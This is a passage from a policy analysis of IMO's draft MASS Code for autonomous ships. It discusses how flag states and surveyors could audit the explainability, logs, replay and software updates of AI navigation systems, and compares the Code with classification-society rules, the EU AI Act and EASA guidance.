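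A flag state could reasonably decide that such a policy doesn't comply by itself and require a separate risk calculation that can change the command. The maker might reply that the network assesses risk somewhere in its parameters. If the flag state accepts that reply, it could never show that a network breaches the provision.

### Approval in five steps

Flag states can fill many of these gaps when they approve the ship. The approval process has five steps, which may overlap.

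| Step | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Describes the intended operation and its limits, with a first assessment of the risks |
| Preliminary design approval | Submits a full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, any departures from existing rules, and a test plan |
| Testing and simulation | Carries out the plan and reports the results. Simulation may not replace full-scale trials |
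| Final approval | Links the test results to the agreed requirements and proposes how surveyors should inspect the system in service |
| Operation | Revises the risk assessment and other documents if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The ship can start work during the testing step under a provisional certificate, which the flag state limits to a set period and area.

The test plan should consider how the system reacts to faults and to incorrect or unexpected inputs, including inputs that arrive in the wrong order or at the wrong time. IMO doesn't list explanations or replay as things to test, but the applicant has to agree on the evaluation criteria with the flag state, which may also ask for further information. A flag state can therefore insist on a replay test.

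In a simple test of this kind, a surveyor could pick 300 of the past month's decisions at random and have the maker reproduce each one from the log. If all 300 match, the surveyor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 of the month's decisions would fail to match. Most of the decisions in a random sample would have been made in empty sea, so the surveyor should draw a second sample from encounters with other ships.

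For applicants, a "high degree of transparency" with the flag state during testing is only "strongly recommended", and the code itself is voluntary.

### After a software update

A flag state approves a particular version of the software, but the maker will keep changing it. IMO calls for additional surveys after major modifications, besides the annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. Such modifications may include updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system.

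A retrained network can leave all three unchanged. It takes the same inputs, produces the same kind of output and never crashes, yet the ship may turn ten minutes later in a crossing. The list of examples is open-ended, so a flag state could still demand a survey, but a maker who wanted to avoid the cost could argue that none was required. Software changes should also lead the company to re-evaluate the document describing the ship's intended operation. If that document changes, the company needs to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, but retraining may not require any change to the document.

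The certificate won't help a surveyor notice the change, because the attached record lists the key autonomous systems with their functions and descriptions but has no field for the software version. Annual surveys include operational records where appropriate, but if the owner keeps only the minimum 30 days, the surveyor can't review the other eleven months. A flag state could easily fix both problems by requiring the version number on the record and a permanent list of updates.

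### The road to a binding code

The drafters have several years to tighten the wording. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Work on the binding text is due to continue in 2028, which some earlier coverage gave as the earliest date for binding rules.

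Even 2032 may be too early. Several governments considered the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group kept 2030 as the target for adoption but acknowledged that the date was ambitious and might have to be revisited.

Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase to collect evidence of how the voluntary Code works in practice. The Committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to design it. That task passed to the next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December. The phase has no framework, reporting form or data store until that session completes the design.

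If the reporting form covers only incidents and hours at sea, the drafters of the binding code will learn nothing from it about the quality of the logs. They would learn a lot if it also included questions about whether anyone had tried to replay a decision from the log and whether the replay worked. According to the IMO, Japan has proposed a standardised feedback form, and the industry association One Sea has proposed standardised data collection. Either could include these questions.

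### Why existing audits don't fit

In the VerifAI study, Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, worked with the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics to examine how an authority might audit these products. Stach and colleagues surveyed 18 systems and looked for gaps in European and German regulation. They concluded that current rules and audit processes don't cover products based on machine learning, and that black-box behaviour makes auditing even harder.

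The lack of a performance standard and the difficulty of reading a neural network need different remedies. An approval body tests a radar against a standard that lists what a radar must do and how to measure it. It has no comparable list for a camera system that picks out fishing boats, so it has no basis for failing the product. Making the network readable would not solve that problem, but a performance standard would, even if the network remained unreadable.

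Products of this kind include Avikus's HiNAS, a navigation assistant for ships, and BSB AI's Oscar, which watches for floating objects. An authority could test either product on images that people have labelled and count the vessels it misses. The authority would have to keep those images from the makers and replace them from time to time.

The BSH also took part in developing the MASS Code, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Autonomous Navigation on Water*. The agency therefore helped produce both a study in which auditors need not know how a network works and a code under which software should be explainable. These positions are compatible if paragraph 10.4 calls for auditable methods and documents, but hard to reconcile if it calls for the reason behind every turn. This doesn't establish what IMO's members intended, but it suggests that one well-informed participant could accept the less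 demanding reading.

### Classification societies

Flag states often leave surveys to classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them, with shipowners paying for the inspections. Kei (2026), a vice-president of the American classification society ABS, describes autonomy in *MASS Momentum* as a continuum that still relies on people, and stresses that regulatory bodies are responsible for providing strong oversight. Much of that oversight would fall to classification societies such as ABS.

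The societies' rules resemble the Code's approval process. DLR's *AMISIA Schlussbericht*, the final report of a German research project, says DNV's guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships covers how developers should document their technology and involve the authorities. The French society Bureau Veritas's guideline provides a regulatory framework.

DNV has since added class notations, labels that show which of a ship's functions are remote or autonomous. The notations took effect in January 2025 and distinguish decision support, remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. ABS's requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions likewise start from the intended operation and its risks. The societies differ in how they classify ships, but none appears to set a measurable test of whether an explanation matches what a network did.

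Rules for ordinary shipboard software may be useful to a surveyor checking an AI collision-avoidance planner. In a footnote, IMO refers to the International Association of Classification Societies' requirement E22 for computer-based systems, which includes controls on software versions and changes. Applied to a planner, these controls would supply the version history that the ship's certificate lacks. The surveyor would still need to run test encounters to find out whether a new version turns later than the old one.

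### European law and the aviation regulator

The European Union's AI Act applies to marine equipment only indirectly. Makers of some other safety-critical products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements themselves, but marine equipment, like aircraft, cars and trains, is still regulated under its own older law. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes specifications and testing standards under that law, the Marine Equipment Directive.

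Those requirements include automatic event logs, human oversight, and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. They could eventually apply to ships' navigation systems. Until the Commission adopts such standards, the Act's high-risk rules do not require a maker to explain to a marine inspector why its system turned a ship. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but the delay has little effect on navigation equipment, which was never directly subject to most of those duties.

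Aircraft are in the same group, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. The guidance separates the explanations that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from those that a pilot needs in flight, whereas IMO refers to "relevant personnel" without distinguishing between them.

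EASA's objectives also require an applicant to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user, and to provide a way to retrieve that data. The applicant must also ensure that the explanations given to users are valid. This comes close to requiring explanations to be faithful, although the applicant still has to find a convincing way to demonstrate that they are.

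EASA began consulting on a formal version in November 2025, so these are still proposals. The 2024 guidance also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind most learned manoeuvring at sea. The arrangement would be hard to copy in shipping because EASA certifies aircraft designs for the whole European Union, whereas a shipowner can choose among many flag states with very different technical resources.

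### Goals or prescriptions

A goal-based rule sets an outcome and leaves the method to the maker, while a prescriptive rule specifies the method or the measurement. IMO describes parts I and II of the Code as prescriptive and part III as goal-based. Paragraph 10.4 is prescriptive by that description, but a surveyor would have to decide what "appropriate understanding" means before inspecting a ship for it.

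The case for setting goals rather than prescribing methods is strong while methods are changing this fast. If in 2020 IMO had required a SHAP chart for every manoeuvre, owners would now be paying for charts that cannot support a finding about why a ship turned. Makers would also have had less reason to develop comparisons between manoeuvres or separate values for each ship. During the negotiations, some governments also warned against unintended barriers to new technology.

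How well a goal works depends on the authority that interprets it. Developing countries told the Committee that they lacked the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. An authority without software engineers can't judge whether a maker's account of its network is adequate, so it will probably accept whatever the maker submits. It can still check that a log contains the required fields or that a test result meets the pass mark.

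Regulators could leave the method of explanation open and still prescribe the evidence. The requirements below are illustrations.

| Aim | A requirement that surveyors could test | What a maker might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Record every input the planner processed, its outputs and the software version | Networks that steer from video would need terabytes |
| Replay | Reproduce 300 randomly chosen decisions from the log | The maker has to keep old versions in working order for years |
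| Faithful explanations | Change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the command changes | A correct explanation can fail |
| Oversight | Operators stop an agreed share of bad manoeuvres in a simulator | People are more alert when they know someone is testing them |
| Updates | Rerun an agreed set of encounters after any change to the network | Urgent corrections take longer to reach ships |

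The faithfulness test can wrongly reject a correct explanation. Suppose two ships approach from starboard, either of which would make own ship turn, and the explanation names the nearer one. When the surveyor removes that ship from the inputs, own ship still turns because of the other, so the explanation appears false. The surveyor can deal with this by removing the other ship first and then repeating the test. A regulator should also set the pass mark over many encounters, since a single mismatch may occur even when the explanation is correct.

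Prescribing which fields to log creates a different risk, that makers will log only those fields. A company could log every required field and still leave out the one that would have revealed a new kind of fault. Regulators should therefore keep the requirement for a complete record alongside the list, so that an authority can object to an omission that nobody foresaw.

Individual flag states could adopt requirements like these now, but they would risk losing business, because an owner who dislikes a replay test can move the ship to another register. Under IMO's provisions, the old certificate lapses on transfer, and the new flag state should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. But as long as the Code leaves "explainable" undefined, that state may be satisfied with much less than a replay test.
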